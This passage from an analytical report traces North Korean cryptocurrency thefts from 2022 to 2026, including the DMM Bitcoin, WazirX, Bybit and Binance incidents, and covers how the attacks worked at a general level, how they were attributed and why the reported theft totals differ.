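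On 14 April the FBI blamed Lazarus, and the Treasury sanctioned the address that held the coins. The FBI published no evidence, and Sky Mavis's statements about the culprits repeat the FBI's finding. The attribution is stronger than the one for Coincheck because it is backed by a criminal investigation, but outsiders can check little beyond the movement of the coins.

### From exchanges to their suppliers

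The FBI also blamed the same hackers for stealing $100 million from the Horizon bridge, which belonged to the blockchain company Harmony. In mid-2023 they took about $100 million from users of Atomic Wallet, a program for storing one's own coins. They also took $60 million from Alphapo and $37 million from CoinsPaid, both payment companies. All these figures appear in The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea's TraderTraitor* (2024). None of the three 2023 victims was an ordinary exchange, so the hackers had already widened their targets to other cryptocurrency firms.

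GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code, described this shift in a 2023 warning. The hackers posed as developers or recruiters on GitHub, LinkedIn, Slack and Telegram. Most of their targets worked in cryptocurrency, but some worked for companies that sold services to cryptocurrency firms.

North Korean hackers had also learned to tamper with a supplier's software. In 2023 they used a trading program called X_TRADER to break into the telephone software company 3CX, then hid malware in the product that 3CX sent its customers. Other North Koreans got inside companies by taking remote programming jobs under false names. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team attributes nine thefts in 2024, worth about $23 million in total, to such workers.

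Suppliers were tempting targets because many exchanges paid a custody company to store their private keys and provide the software that staff used to request and approve transfers. This was meant to protect an exchange if hackers broke into its own systems, but a hacker inside the custody company could get around safeguards such as transfer limits and use one break-in to attack several exchanges.

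### DMM Bitcoin, May 2024

The Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, then worth about $308 million, in this way. In late March 2024, a hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted an employee of Ginco, the Japanese company that supplied DMM's wallet software. The supposed job test was a malicious Python script that the hacker had placed on GitHub, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024).

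Japanese police worked out how such tests work and published their findings in an alert, the Japanese Financial Services Agency's *北朝鮮を背景とするサイバー攻撃グループ TraderTraitor によるサイバー攻撃について* (2024). The hacker studies the target's online profile and opens with a flattering or harmless message, such as saying he wants to learn programming from the target or asking the target to fix a bug. He may suggest moving to another messaging service, probably one that lets him later delete his messages from the target's records.

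Then the hacker sends the engineer a short program that is meant to fetch data from several servers but supposedly doesn't work. All but one of the servers may be genuine. The hacker has written one of the functions that process the replies so that it can run whatever it receives as code. When the engineer starts the program to find the bug, the hacker's server replies with malware. An engineer who read the program first might see only a simple tool with an untidy function.

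The malware collects saved passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. Someone who copies a session cookie can often get into the user's account without the password or a second check by phone. The hackers used stolen cookies to impersonate the Ginco employee.

In late May a DMM employee made a genuine transfer request. American and Japanese investigators say the hackers "likely" used their access at Ginco to alter it and send the bitcoin to their own accounts. The request had come from the right person through the usual supplier, so DMM's staff had no forged order to catch.

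The exchange borrowed 55 billion yen (about $367 million at the time) to cover the loss and announced in December that it would close. Japan's financial regulator found "serious problems" in how DMM managed the risks of its systems, and complained to The Record that the company's report had not analysed the root cause. The public therefore knows a good deal about how the Ginco employee was tricked but little about how the last step of the theft worked.

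The attribution is one of the better ones for a cryptocurrency theft. The Tokyo police and a national cyber investigation unit did much of the work and announced the result in December 2024 with the FBI and the US Defense Department's cyber crime centre. They described in detail how the theft was carried out but did not publish the evidence linking it to North Korea.

### Misleading the people who approve

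Two months after the DMM theft, hackers took about $235 million from WazirX, an Indian exchange. WazirX kept the coins in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. Moving them required three signatures from WazirX staff and one from its custody company, Liminal.

All four signatures were genuine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had broken into the three devices WazirX staff used to approve the transfer. Security researchers suspect that the hackers altered the request on its way to the signers, who thought they were approving an ordinary transfer but actually approved a change to the smart contract that let the hackers send the coins wherever they liked. This account is unconfirmed, and Liminal has rejected WazirX's accusations. WazirX lost 45% of its customers' assets.

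The attribution is also a little weaker for WazirX than for DMM. In the joint statement of January 2025, all three governments blamed North Korea for the DMM theft, but only the United States and South Korea blamed it for WazirX, relying on industry analysis.

At KuCoin the hackers took keys and signed for themselves. At Ronin they deceived an engineer and collected enough signing power to reach the threshold. At DMM and WazirX they apparently left the keys in place and got the rightful holders to sign. This change was important because multi-signature approval gave WazirX no protection if every signer saw the same false request. The same method brought the hackers about $1.5 billion at Bybit seven months after WazirX.

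The hackers had already shown staff doctored records in the Vietnamese and Bangladeshi bank operations, but only to buy time by hiding a theft that had already happened. In 2024 they showed staff false information before the approval, and this led to the theft itself. Some of the same people may have been involved. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Reuters in 2026 that some of the regime's most experienced operators, formerly of APT38, now staff TraderTraitor. He did not say how he knew. Hackers also continued to use older methods, stealing keys wherever a firm guarded them badly.

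### How official opinion changed

In 2019 officials mainly stressed the scale of the thefts. Hugh Griffiths, who headed the UN panel, pointed to the amounts of money and called the operations "highly coordinated and disciplined" (quoted in Computing, *UN report blames North Korean attackers for theft of $571 million*). Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, until then the panel's finance expert, described the attacks on banks and exchanges as increasingly sophisticated in an interview with 38 North (2019). Neither statement separates improvements in hacking from the choice of richer, less secure targets.

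On 18 April 2022, four days after the FBI's finding on Ronin, American agencies issued a much more practical warning. They listed the fake programs, which they called TraderTraitor, and told companies what their employees should look out for. They described the people behind the programs as a state-sponsored group that the security industry already knew as Lazarus, APT38, BlueNoroff or Stardust Chollima. Within two years officials were using TraderTraitor as the name of the group.

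In 2022 the agencies mainly advised companies to install updates, train staff to recognise phishing and require a second check at login, general advice that would have suited almost any company. By December 2024 the Japanese authorities were recommending measures against one specific opponent. They told engineers to ask new contacts for a video call, to be suspicious of any who kept refusing, and never to run a stranger's code on a work computer. They advised companies to plant false passwords in employees' browsers, so that any attempt to use one would reveal the intruder, and to look for logins made while the employee's computer was switched off. Officials had evidently come to expect that some employees would be fooled and that a stolen login might look normal.

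In October 2025, the eleven governments of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team made the strongest official judgment of North Korea's cyber program, putting its sophistication close to that of China's and Russia's. They called TraderTraitor the country's most sophisticated group for stealing cryptocurrency. The comparison with China and Russia covers the whole program, including spying, and the only basis they gave for it is unpublished information from member governments.

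## 2025 and 2026: the Bybit and Binance thefts

On 21 February 2025, the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion when its staff approved what they thought was a routine transfer of ether out of a cold wallet. Several of them had to sign, using software from an outside supplier, Safe. The hackers had taken over the computer of a developer at Safe and used his access to alter the web page where customers review their transfers. The altered page worked normally for everybody except Bybit. It showed Bybit's signers the transfer they expected but sent a different request to the devices that held their keys, which did not display it in a form the signers could easily check. By signing it, they replaced the program that governed the wallet with one the hackers had written, and the hackers then emptied the wallet.

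The method resembled the one suspected at WazirX, but Bybit lost more than six times as much, and from a wallet whose keys stayed offline. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits blockchain programs, lists the theft as a "Cold Wallet Compromise" of $1.4 billion. The FBI's figure is $1.5 billion, probably because the two used different prices for ether. Keeping keys offline stops thieves from copying them, but the Bybit hackers did not need a copy, only one approval that gave them control of the whole wallet rather than a single payment. The thieves at Binance did something similar in October 2026.

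### Drift and Bitget

On 1 April 2026 the cryptocurrency trading platform Drift lost about $285 million in an attack that BlockSec (2026), a blockchain security company, classed as phishing. BlockSec counted eight other attacks across the industry that week and attributed most of them to errors in programs, permissions or settings. Those eight together cost less than $2 million, so the loss at Drift was about 170 times as large.

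In September the exchange Bitget lost about $387 million. It took about four days to reopen bitcoin withdrawals and eight to restore every asset, according to The Block's *Binance* (2026), which analyzes how Binance handled its own theft a month later.

Neither theft should be included in a North Korean total based only on its size, target and method. North Korea is a natural suspect in both cases because its hackers have robbed this kind of company for years and usually get in by deceiving an employee, but ordinary criminals use phishing too.

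### How much Binance has disclosed

Almost everything public about how the Binance theft worked comes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. In its *Security Incident Update*, published early on 30 October, a few hours after the theft, Binance said it suspected a single laptop belonging to a DevOps engineer (someone who maintains the systems a company uses to build and run its software). It had found no sign that any private key had leaked. The company soon announced that it had found other points of entry, as IBTimes UK's *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack May Have Started With One Engineer's Laptop* (2026) reported, and its co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said investigators had not held any individual responsible.

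On 3 November Binance published a longer initial report, which describes a campaign of about five months against several employees. Because the report covers Binance's own failure, the company has an interest in making the attackers look formidable. It also left out some technical details so that other attackers could not use them, according to Anadolu Agency's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026). Binance has hired outside security firms to review its systems and findings, but in early December it had still not said when they would finish, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026).

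The broad sequence is still credible, because it embarrasses Binance in several places and anyone can check the transfers on public ledgers. Binance's own account is the only source for the steps inside its network.

### June: a tampered installer

In June 2026 an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet systems used a search engine to look for a popular AI coding tool. To install it, he downloaded Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. He got his copy through a misleading advertisement, according to C5N's *Ciberataque histórico a Binance* (2026), and someone had tampered with it.

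Binance's security team noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, which was a good response by ordinary standards. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who his colleagues on the wallet team were.

It is unclear whether the attackers were targeting this engineer in particular. A search advertisement can reach anyone who types the right words, so they may have targeted programmers broadly and found out afterwards who had fallen for it. The lure used a popular topic, as TraderTraitor's AI-themed trading programs had in earlier years.

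### September: a job interview

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the next victim was a software engineer looking for a new job. His profile on a real recruitment platform mentioned his work at Binance. Someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company messaged him there and arranged a first interview with a supposed HR employee. *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that the interviewer shared social media accounts filled with personal photos and videos to win his trust. The engineer then had a second interview with a man claiming to be the chief executive.

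The engineer then had to complete a programming assignment, which he downloaded onto his work computer. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. When he set up the project, hidden code replaced the legitimate program pyenv with a malicious copy. Programmers use pyenv to switch between versions of Python, so its presence on his computer would not have looked odd. The malicious copy opened a command shell, through which the attackers could run instructions, and communicated with a server they controlled.

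The hackers mostly used methods that the Japanese police already knew from the DMM Bitcoin theft, but this time they deceived an employee of the exchange itself instead of one at its supplier.

Binance called the program "0-day malware" because its security software had not detected it. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, objected that there is no such thing. "Zero-day" describes flaws in software, and the attackers needed none because the engineer ran their program himself. "You had two employees who got convinced to download and execute malware," Dormann wrote. He is right, and the difference matters for judging the thieves' skill, because finding a zero-day in a well-defended product can take specialists months, while writing a program that antivirus software has not seen before is routine for a competent criminal group.

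Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks during 2026, many of them using fake interviews or malicious developer tools, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Changpeng Zhao, the company's co-founder, wrote that the attackers had targeted hundreds of employees and systems over months or years and got into only a few. If those numbers are roughly right, Binance's defences worked nearly every time, but attackers who can easily try again can tolerate a very high failure rate.

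After the theft, Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra called for controls on what staff can download and run on company laptops, much as the FBI had in 2024. The thieves approached programmers, who are the hardest staff to restrict in this way because they write and test new programs every day.

### 20 October: the internal AI tool

The interviewed engineer did not have the access the thieves wanted, so they used his computer to reach people who did. On 20 October, with the help of an AI tool that Binance staff used internally, they gained control of the computers of two colleagues who worked on the wallets. One was the DevOps engineer whose previous computer they had infected in June. The other wrote wallet software.

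The biggest gap in the story is how the AI tool helped the attackers. Mynavi News noted that Binance did not say which of the tool's functions they abused. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* described a flaw in the tool, but Binance's phrase, "compromised internal AI tooling", leaves open whether there was one. An attacker who controls an employee's computer can often misuse a tool that is working as intended, because the tool accepts the employee's instructions. AI developers have the same kind of tools on their own networks, so the missing detail matters beyond cryptocurrency.

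The thieves next needed a token for deploying containers, and they found one on the DevOps engineer's computer. A container is a program packaged with everything it needs to run, so that a company can start it on any of its servers. The token was a stored credential that let whoever held it start a container. Binance had replaced the engineer's computer and credentials in June, but by October his laptop again held a powerful credential that an intruder could copy.

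The knowledge gained in June probably helped, because the attackers already knew this engineer's role and his colleagues' names and did not have to search a large company for the right people. They then waited nine days. Binance has not publicly explained the wait, but the attackers could have used it to study the wallet system or prepare accounts to receive the money.

### 29 October: the signing service

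On the day of the theft, the attackers used credentials stolen from the DevOps engineer to log in to the other wallet engineer's computer. They deployed their own container and used it to run a script that reached Binance's wallet-signing service.

Binance protects its hot wallets with multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties each hold a share of a private key and sign together without ever assembling the full key. A thief who breaks into one party gets only a useless fragment. But the wallets have to pay customers all day, so Binance also needs a service that can request signatures automatically. Once the attackers could send requests to that service, they could get valid signatures without stealing any key, which is consistent with Binance's finding that no key had leaked.

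Their requests bypassed the normal withdrawal process. Binance has not published a full list of the checks in that process, but exchanges commonly limit amounts and screen destinations. Any checks the signing service made itself did not stop billions of dollars from leaving. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security told ITPro it was "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to a transaction of that size, and argued that Binance should have divided its assets so that one intruder could not reach so much.

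According to Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, five hot wallets sent the thieves 233.46 million XRP between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC. Wallets on two other blockchains, Solana and Optimism, then sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP. The large transfers set off an internal alert, and Binance began to investigate. Meanwhile, another hot wallet sent out 18,270 bitcoin. That transfer was worth about $1.1 billion at a price of about $60,000 per bitcoin, which is implied by Binance's bitcoin holdings in late November.

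TRM Labs found that the thieves took assets from wallets on ten blockchains and that most of the money was gone within 20 minutes, according to GeekWeek's *Największa kradzież kryptowalut w historii. Słynna giełda kończy sprawę* (2026). Some press accounts say the whole theft took four minutes, but that time covers only the XRP. Even 20 minutes left the staff on duty very little time to notice the transfers, rule out an internal error, and decide to shut down withdrawals at the world's largest exchange.

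### A permission that survived the shutdown

The thieves then turned to the wallets on Ethereum, where they used a feature called EIP-7702. The name stands for Ethereum Improvement Proposal 7702, and the feature has been part of Ethereum since May 2025. It works like this:

1. An ordinary Ethereum account has no program attached to it. It moves money only when someone signs a transaction with its private key.
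2. Under EIP-7702 the keyholder can sign a different kind of message, an authorisation that names a smart contract. Once the network has recorded it, the account can run that contract's program.
3. From then on, anyone whom the program accepts can make the account act, without a new signature from the account's own key.
4. The permission stays on the blockchain until the keyholder signs another authorisation that replaces or clears it.

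The feature has legitimate uses, such as combining several payments into one transaction or letting somebody else pay the fee. *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues, describes it as a way to make an ordinary account programmable while keeping its address. The paper also warns that the feature changes which parts of the system users have to trust, which makes new kinds of attack possible. A thief who owns the contract can spend from the account.

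At Binance, the attackers used the signing service to authorise their own contract. Binance says this gave the contract partial rights to act for one of the exchange's hot wallets, which Help Net Security identifies as Binance14.

The attackers first had to deal with a safeguard called the nonce, a counter that goes up each time an Ethereum account sends a transaction. An authorisation works only if it carries the account's current nonce, and a busy hot wallet's nonce changes constantly. Finance.ua reported that the attackers sent 50 signing transactions to manipulate the nonce and create the permissions. Presumably they wanted the number in a prepared authorisation to match the wallet's nonce when the network processed it.

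Binance halted withdrawals, which stopped its own systems from sending money but did not stop the contract, because the contract's permission was recorded on the blockchain and remained valid. To revoke it, Binance had to sign a new authorisation from the affected wallet. MPC slowed this down because no single person held a key that could sign the cancellation at once, so staff had to design a special procedure. They completed it at 00:10 UTC on 30 October, about four hours after the first XRP left.

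The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, had been waiting for confirmation. According to Finance.ua's times, it was confirmed at 23:56, fourteen minutes before Binance cancelled the permission, but Help Net Security reports that it was confirmed after the cancellation. Both report that no others followed.

C5N reported that the thieves used EIP-7702 to keep Binance from immediately stopping them. That is plausible, and the delegation did have that effect, but they may also have used it simply because a contract can move many kinds of token together. An Ethereum wallet at a big exchange holds many kinds, and each normally needs its own transfer.

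The feature had been abused before. OpenZeppelin gave exploits involving EIP-7702 their own heading in its January review, and Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) called phishing with EIP-7702 one of the most critical risks to wallets in the first half of the year. A phisher has to trick an account's owner into signing the authorisation, but the Binance thieves had a service that signed for them. They had taken a known trick against careless individuals and worked out what it would do to an exchange that relied on being able to stop withdrawals. This required a good understanding of Binance's arrangements, as the Ronin theft had required an understanding of Sky Mavis's, but it did not depend on a secret flaw in Ethereum, which worked as designed.

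### Stolen, frozen, returned and repaid

Reports of the theft use several totals that look contradictory, mostly because they measure different things.

Binance first estimated the theft at about $6.3 billion, and its report of 3 November gives $6.34 billion. Another figure in circulation, $6.36 billion, is about 0.3% higher. Bitcoin's price alone fell 3.5% in the four hours after the theft, so valuing the coins at a different moment would easily account for the gap. TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* gave $6.7 billion, which is harder to explain. Binance knows best what left its wallets, so $6.34 billion is the safer figure.

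On the first day, Binance said about $3 billion had been frozen. Four days later it put the amount "frozen or intercepted" at $2.85 billion, and in December Teng told an interviewer it was between $2.7 billion and $3 billion. These are probably rounded versions of the same amount. The $1.2 billion covered by the US Justice Department's court order to freeze or seize funds, which TechRadar reported on 13 November, probably overlaps with it, since Binance's estimate did not rise afterwards.

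Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi, where it is mainly regulated, according to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. The order forbids the thieves to move what they keep on exchanges, but no court can stop them from moving coins in wallets whose keys they control, as UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack* explained. The full $6.5 billion is therefore not necessarily frozen. In practice, the order gives Binance a legal basis for asking companies to hand over what they have frozen.

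By early December Binance had received $27.8 million in this way. The money was in USD1, a dollar token that BitGo issues for a company backed by President Trump's family. BitGo's program can move frozen tokens without the holder's consent, and BitGo used it to send the thieves' tokens to Binance.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $6.34 billion | value of the coins that left Binance's wallets | Binance's report |
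| $2.85 billion | stolen coins that the thieves could not move | Binance's report |
| $1.2 billion | coins covered by the American court order, probably part of the $2.85 billion | TechRadar |
| $27.8 million | coins actually returned to Binance | Jeong |
| more than $6.34 billion | Binance's own money spent on replacing customers' coins | GeekWeek |

The last row has caused the most confusion. Binance repaid its customers quickly. By 1 November it had bought $6 billion worth of replacement coins, or 95% of the loss, according to The Straits Times' *Binance resumes bitcoin, ether withdrawals after covering bulk of stolen US$6.3 billion* (2026), and on 12 November it announced that it had replaced everything. These purchases moved the loss from customers to Binance but recovered nothing from the thieves. Coin Insider's *Binance Co-CEO Apologizes for Hack, SAFU Timeline Unclear* makes the same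 distinction and adds that Binance has not established how much of the frozen money will eventually reduce its loss.

The replacement money came from Binance's treasury, surplus in an insurance fund for futures trading, and its emergency reserve, the Secure Asset Fund for Users (SAFU). In early December SAFU held $500 million, half its target, and Teng gave no date for refilling it.

The Block estimated the loss at about 4.4% of Binance's holdings, the smallest share in any exchange theft for which it had an estimate. WazirX had lost close to half. That explains how Binance could remain solvent after a theft four times the size of Bybit's. The Block also compared Binance's recovery favourably with Bitget's, because Binance began reopening withdrawals on 1 November, after three days. But Binance didn't lift its last theft-related restrictions until 26 November, four weeks after the theft,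 whereas Bitget had restored everything in eight days.

### Where the rest of the money went

Subtracting the frozen $2.85 billion leaves about $3.5 billion that the thieves could still move. Elliptic, a British firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that on 20 November about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft. This suggests that more than $1 billion had left those wallets in three weeks, but the estimate is rough because the figures come from different firms and dates.

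Elliptic's founder, Tom Robinson, thought the hackers still controlled most of the assets and saw little evidence that anyone had cashed them out. Stolen coins are of limited use to a government until someone exchanges them for ordinary money or goods, so how much North Korea will gain from the theft is still unknown, but it is bound to be less than $6.34 billion.

At least $247 million went through CoinJoin, which combines several users' bitcoin in one transaction so that an observer cannot easily tell which output belongs to whom. One coordinator, known only by a pseudonym, arranged nearly all the CoinJoin transactions that Elliptic identified.

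The FBI first reported that the thieves were converting the stolen assets mainly into ether, and Elliptic later found them converting the assets into bitcoin. Both can be true at different stages, because ether is convenient for exchanging the many tokens that run on Ethereum, while CoinJoin works only with bitcoin.

Robinson also noticed that the activity was increasingly concentrated in certain hours of the day. He thought the thieves might be passing the coins to professional launderers working from China. But working hours are weak evidence, since people in different countries share time zones and can work at night, and Robinson did not claim that the timing was conclusive.

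### Attribution and denial

The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea on 31 October, using its usual name for the hackers, TraderTraitor. Binance's report repeats this finding without making its own identification. The company said it suspected North Korea of the 57 attacks it had blocked.

On 2 November, Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior ruling party official, called the FBI's claim a "grave political provocation", The Block reported.

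The public case for North Korean responsibility rests on tracing by TRM Labs and Chainalysis, which agrees with the FBI's finding, and on the method, which closely resembles earlier thefts, from the fake recruiter to the interest in how a company approves its transfers. Such resemblance is weaker evidence than it was in 2022, because American and Japanese authorities have since published guidance on recognising the method, which another group could use to copy it. An imitator would also have needed months of patience, people who could play the parts in several interviews, and a way to move the stolen coins afterwards as North Korean thieves do. A criminal gang that could do all this would have little reason to imitate those movements, except perhaps to shift the blame.

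North Korean responsibility is therefore very likely, but the FBI's published evidence is much thinner than in the 2018 complaint against Park Jin Hyok. The American court order adds little, since a court can freeze stolen money without finding out who stole it. The information that has emerged since mid-November is mainly about the money (Elliptic's tracing, the Abu Dhabi order of 18 November and the small first repayment), and none of it points to another culprit.

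### Automation and the thieves' use of AI

Constantin reported that security experts think groups like TraderTraitor may be using AI to carry out their thefts, but the published facts about the Binance theft do not confirm this.

AI appears twice in Binance's account, as the bait in June and as the internal tool in October. In both cases it was a product that Binance's staff wanted or used, so neither case shows whether the thieves had AI systems of their own. Misusing a company's assistant from an employee's computer depends more on access than on having one's own AI.

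Accounts of Binance's report describe false names, false jobs and a false company, none of which requires AI. The live video interviews are the easiest place to suspect its use, because software can now alter a face or a voice convincingly, but the Redbanc interview of 2018 took place before such software was good enough to help. AI may well have made the messages more fluent or helped fill the social media accounts more quickly, and outsiders would have difficulty noticing.

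There is good evidence of automation, which doesn't require AI. The thieves used a prepared script to take assets from ten blockchains, most of them in 20 minutes. According to Elliptic, they then dispersed the coins through more than 20,000 wallets within a week. By 20 November the firm had followed the coins through more than 27,000 wallets and about 90,000 transactions on at least 16 blockchains. That is about 4,000 transactions a day, or nearly three a minute around the clock, which nobody would do by hand. Ordinary programs can create wallets and split payments at that rate, and launderers used them long before current AI models existed.

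The script also gave defenders less time to respond. At Bangladesh Bank in 2016, the thieves had needed a long weekend. At Binance, they spent about five months targeting employees and personally deceived at least two into running a program. They then took the money in less time than a company would normally need to assemble the people who could stop them.

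## What the theft totals do and do not measure

In one evening, the Binance theft doubled TRM Labs' count of the cryptocurrency North Korea has stolen since 2017. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the new total at about $12.8 billion over 100 incidents, with $7.4 billion of it in 2026. Ten months earlier, in an analysis republished by Asia Times, Chainalysis had taken the smaller total for 2025 as a sign of "increasing sophistication and patience". Skill affects how much the hackers steal, but so do luck, coin prices and the victim's wealth. A few huge thefts make up most of the total.

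### The yearly figures

The longest yearly series comes from Chainalysis, which values stolen coins at their price on the day of the theft. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році* lists most of the Chainalysis figures, and SecurityWeek gives those for 2019 to 2021. The 2026 figure comes from TRM and covers ten months.

| Year | Stolen |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $29 million |
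| 2018 | $522 million |
| 2019 | $200 million to $300 million |
| 2020 | $200 million to $300 million |
| 2021 | close to $400 million |
| 2022 | $1.65 billion, or $1.1 billion |
| 2023 | $661 million |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion |

Both figures for 2022 come from Chainalysis. Finance.ua gives $1.65 billion. ThaiCERT's *North Korean hackers stole over $1.34 billion worth of cryptocurrency in 2024* (2024) gives $1.1 billion, from a later Chainalysis analysis, and this fits better with the firm's other numbers. At the end of 2025, Chainalysis estimated that North Korea had stolen at least $6.75 billion altogether. The yearly amounts add up to more than $7 billion with the higher figure for 2022, and to between $6.5 billion and $6.7 billion with the lower one. Chainalysis has probably lowered its estimate for 2022, and the series in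 circulation mixes old and new editions.

Chainalysis warns that its totals usually rise after publication. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), it raised its estimate of all criminal cryptocurrency income in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion because it had since identified more criminals' addresses. That estimate covers every kind of crime, so it doesn't show how much the North Korean figures will change, but the revision is a good reason to treat the latest year's total as provisional.

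### Why the counts differ

The firms disagree most about which thefts to blame on North Korea. One example is the January 2018 theft from Coincheck, a Japanese exchange. *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, a 2026 survey of the thefts, blames North Korea and puts the loss at $530 million. The UN panel also counted Coincheck. Chainalysis evidently left it out, because its total for all of 2018 was less than $530 million, and CryptoSlate's *North Korean hackers are sitting on $170 million worth of unlaundered crypto* reported that the two biggest North Korean thefts up to 2021 had each brought in just over $250 million. Adding Coincheck would double Chainalysis's 2018 total to about $1.05 billion, more than the total for 2023.

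Estimates for 2024 differ similarly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bybit Theft Drives Record-Breaking $2bn Haul for North Korea* (2025), Elliptic counted more than $2 billion stolen in the first nine months of 2025, triple its figure for all of 2024.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | $1.34 billion | $2.02 billion | up 51% |
| *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* | $975 million | $2.06 billion | up 111% |
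| Elliptic | about $0.7 billion | over $2 billion in nine months | up about 200% |

The three totals for 2025 nearly agree because the Bybit theft makes up about three-quarters of each. *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* counts 79 incidents, Elliptic more than 30, and Chainalysis probably about 12, but dozens of small thefts hardly change the sum. Readers cannot settle the differences because Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis declined to tell The Record which other incidents the firm had included (*Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025*, 2025).

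Governments have usually reported lower totals than the firms. The UN panel found that North Korea had stolen $316.4 million between 2019 and November 2020, IFLScience (2022) reported, while Chainalysis's figures for those two years add up to at least $400 million. By 2023 the panel's total was about $3 billion, compared with $3.1 billion to $3.9 billion for Chainalysis, depending on which figure one uses for 2022. In a joint statement in January 2025, the United States, Japan and South Korea blamed North Korea for thefts worth about $659 million, including the one from Upbit in 2019. That is half of what Chainalysis counted for 2024 alone, probably because a government names a theft only when it is ready to defend the accusation in public.

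The totals also depend on which thefts each firm counts. Chainalysis put all cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 at $3.4 billion, and Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft* gives TRM's total as $2.7 billion. The gap is almost exactly the $713 million that Chainalysis says thieves took from individuals' own wallets. TRM counts only hacks and exploits and leaves out phishing, scams and the earnings of North Korean IT workers, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). With individuals' losses set aside, the two firms agree on how much thieves took from companies and differ only on North Korea's share, which Chainalysis puts at 76% and TRM at 64%, a difference of about $300 million.

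*DPRK Crypto Threats Report* also quotes the independent researcher Taylor Monahan, who counts many small thefts from individuals and young companies. It gives her total as $6.75 billion over 263 incidents since 2016, the same sum that Chainalysis reached without most of those small thefts. Either this is a coincidence or somebody has combined her incident count with another source's dollar total, so the figure is not a reliable check on the other totals.

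Valuation causes the smallest differences. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure for that theft than TRM's $6.36 billion or Binance's $6.34 billion. North Korea denies the thefts.

### Growth with and without the biggest thefts

The constant yearly growth rate that best fits the theft totals depends heavily on which years are included. For 2018 to 2025, using $250 million for both 2019 and 2020, the rate is about 30%. Adding 2026 raises it to 41%, and starting from 2017, when the total was tiny, raises it to 55%. Extending these three rates to 2029 would produce very different forecasts from almost the same data.

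The growth rate is unstable because one theft dominates most years. Removing each year's largest theft shows how much of the growth depends on it.

| Year | Total | Largest theft | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.65 billion, or $1.1 billion | Ronin, $0.62 billion | $1.03 billion, or $0.48 billion |
| 2023 | $0.66 billion | Atomic Wallet, $0.10 billion | $0.56 billion |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $0.31 billion | $1.03 billion |
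| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion | $0.52 billion |
| 2026 | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | $1.04 billion |

Between 2022 and 2026 the totals grew by 51% a year, or by 64% with the lower of the two disputed figures for 2022. Excluding the largest thefts, they did not grow with the higher figure and grew by 16% a year with the lower one. The other thefts therefore grew modestly at most, and only if the lower figure is right.

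The 2026 row still comes from a different firm than the others. TRM's own figures show a steeper rise from 2025 to 2026. TRM attributes 64% of the $2.7 billion stolen in 2025 to North Korea, or about $1.7 billion. Subtracting the Bybit theft leaves about $270 million, and the remainder for 2026 is nearly four times that.

TRM found that five thefts (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion. The other 95 incidents averaged about $39 million. A yearly total therefore mostly reflects whether a very large theft succeeded that year. If Binance had stopped the withdrawals after the first few minutes, 2026 might have looked like an ordinary year, even though the hackers would have shown the same skill in getting in.

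Leaving out the largest theft has a drawback, though, because North Korea is aiming for large thefts. It is fairer to count how often it succeeds. The firms blame it for one theft of more than $250 million in each of 2022, 2024 and 2025, and none in 2023. In 2026 TRM blames it for four, from Binance, Bitget, Drift and KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency platform whose bridge the hackers emptied in April by feeding it false data. If the attributions are right, four in ten months is a real increase.

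The attributions are not all equally firm. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) attributes the KelpDAO theft to TraderTraitor, based on where the hackers got the money to prepare the attack and how they laundered the proceeds. It attributes the Drift theft to a different North Korean group that it has not yet identified, while *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes it to the makers of AppleJeus. If North Korea robbed neither Drift nor Bitget, the remainder for 2026 falls from $1.04 billion to less than $0.4 billion, lower than any other year's in the table.

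### Prices, victims and effort

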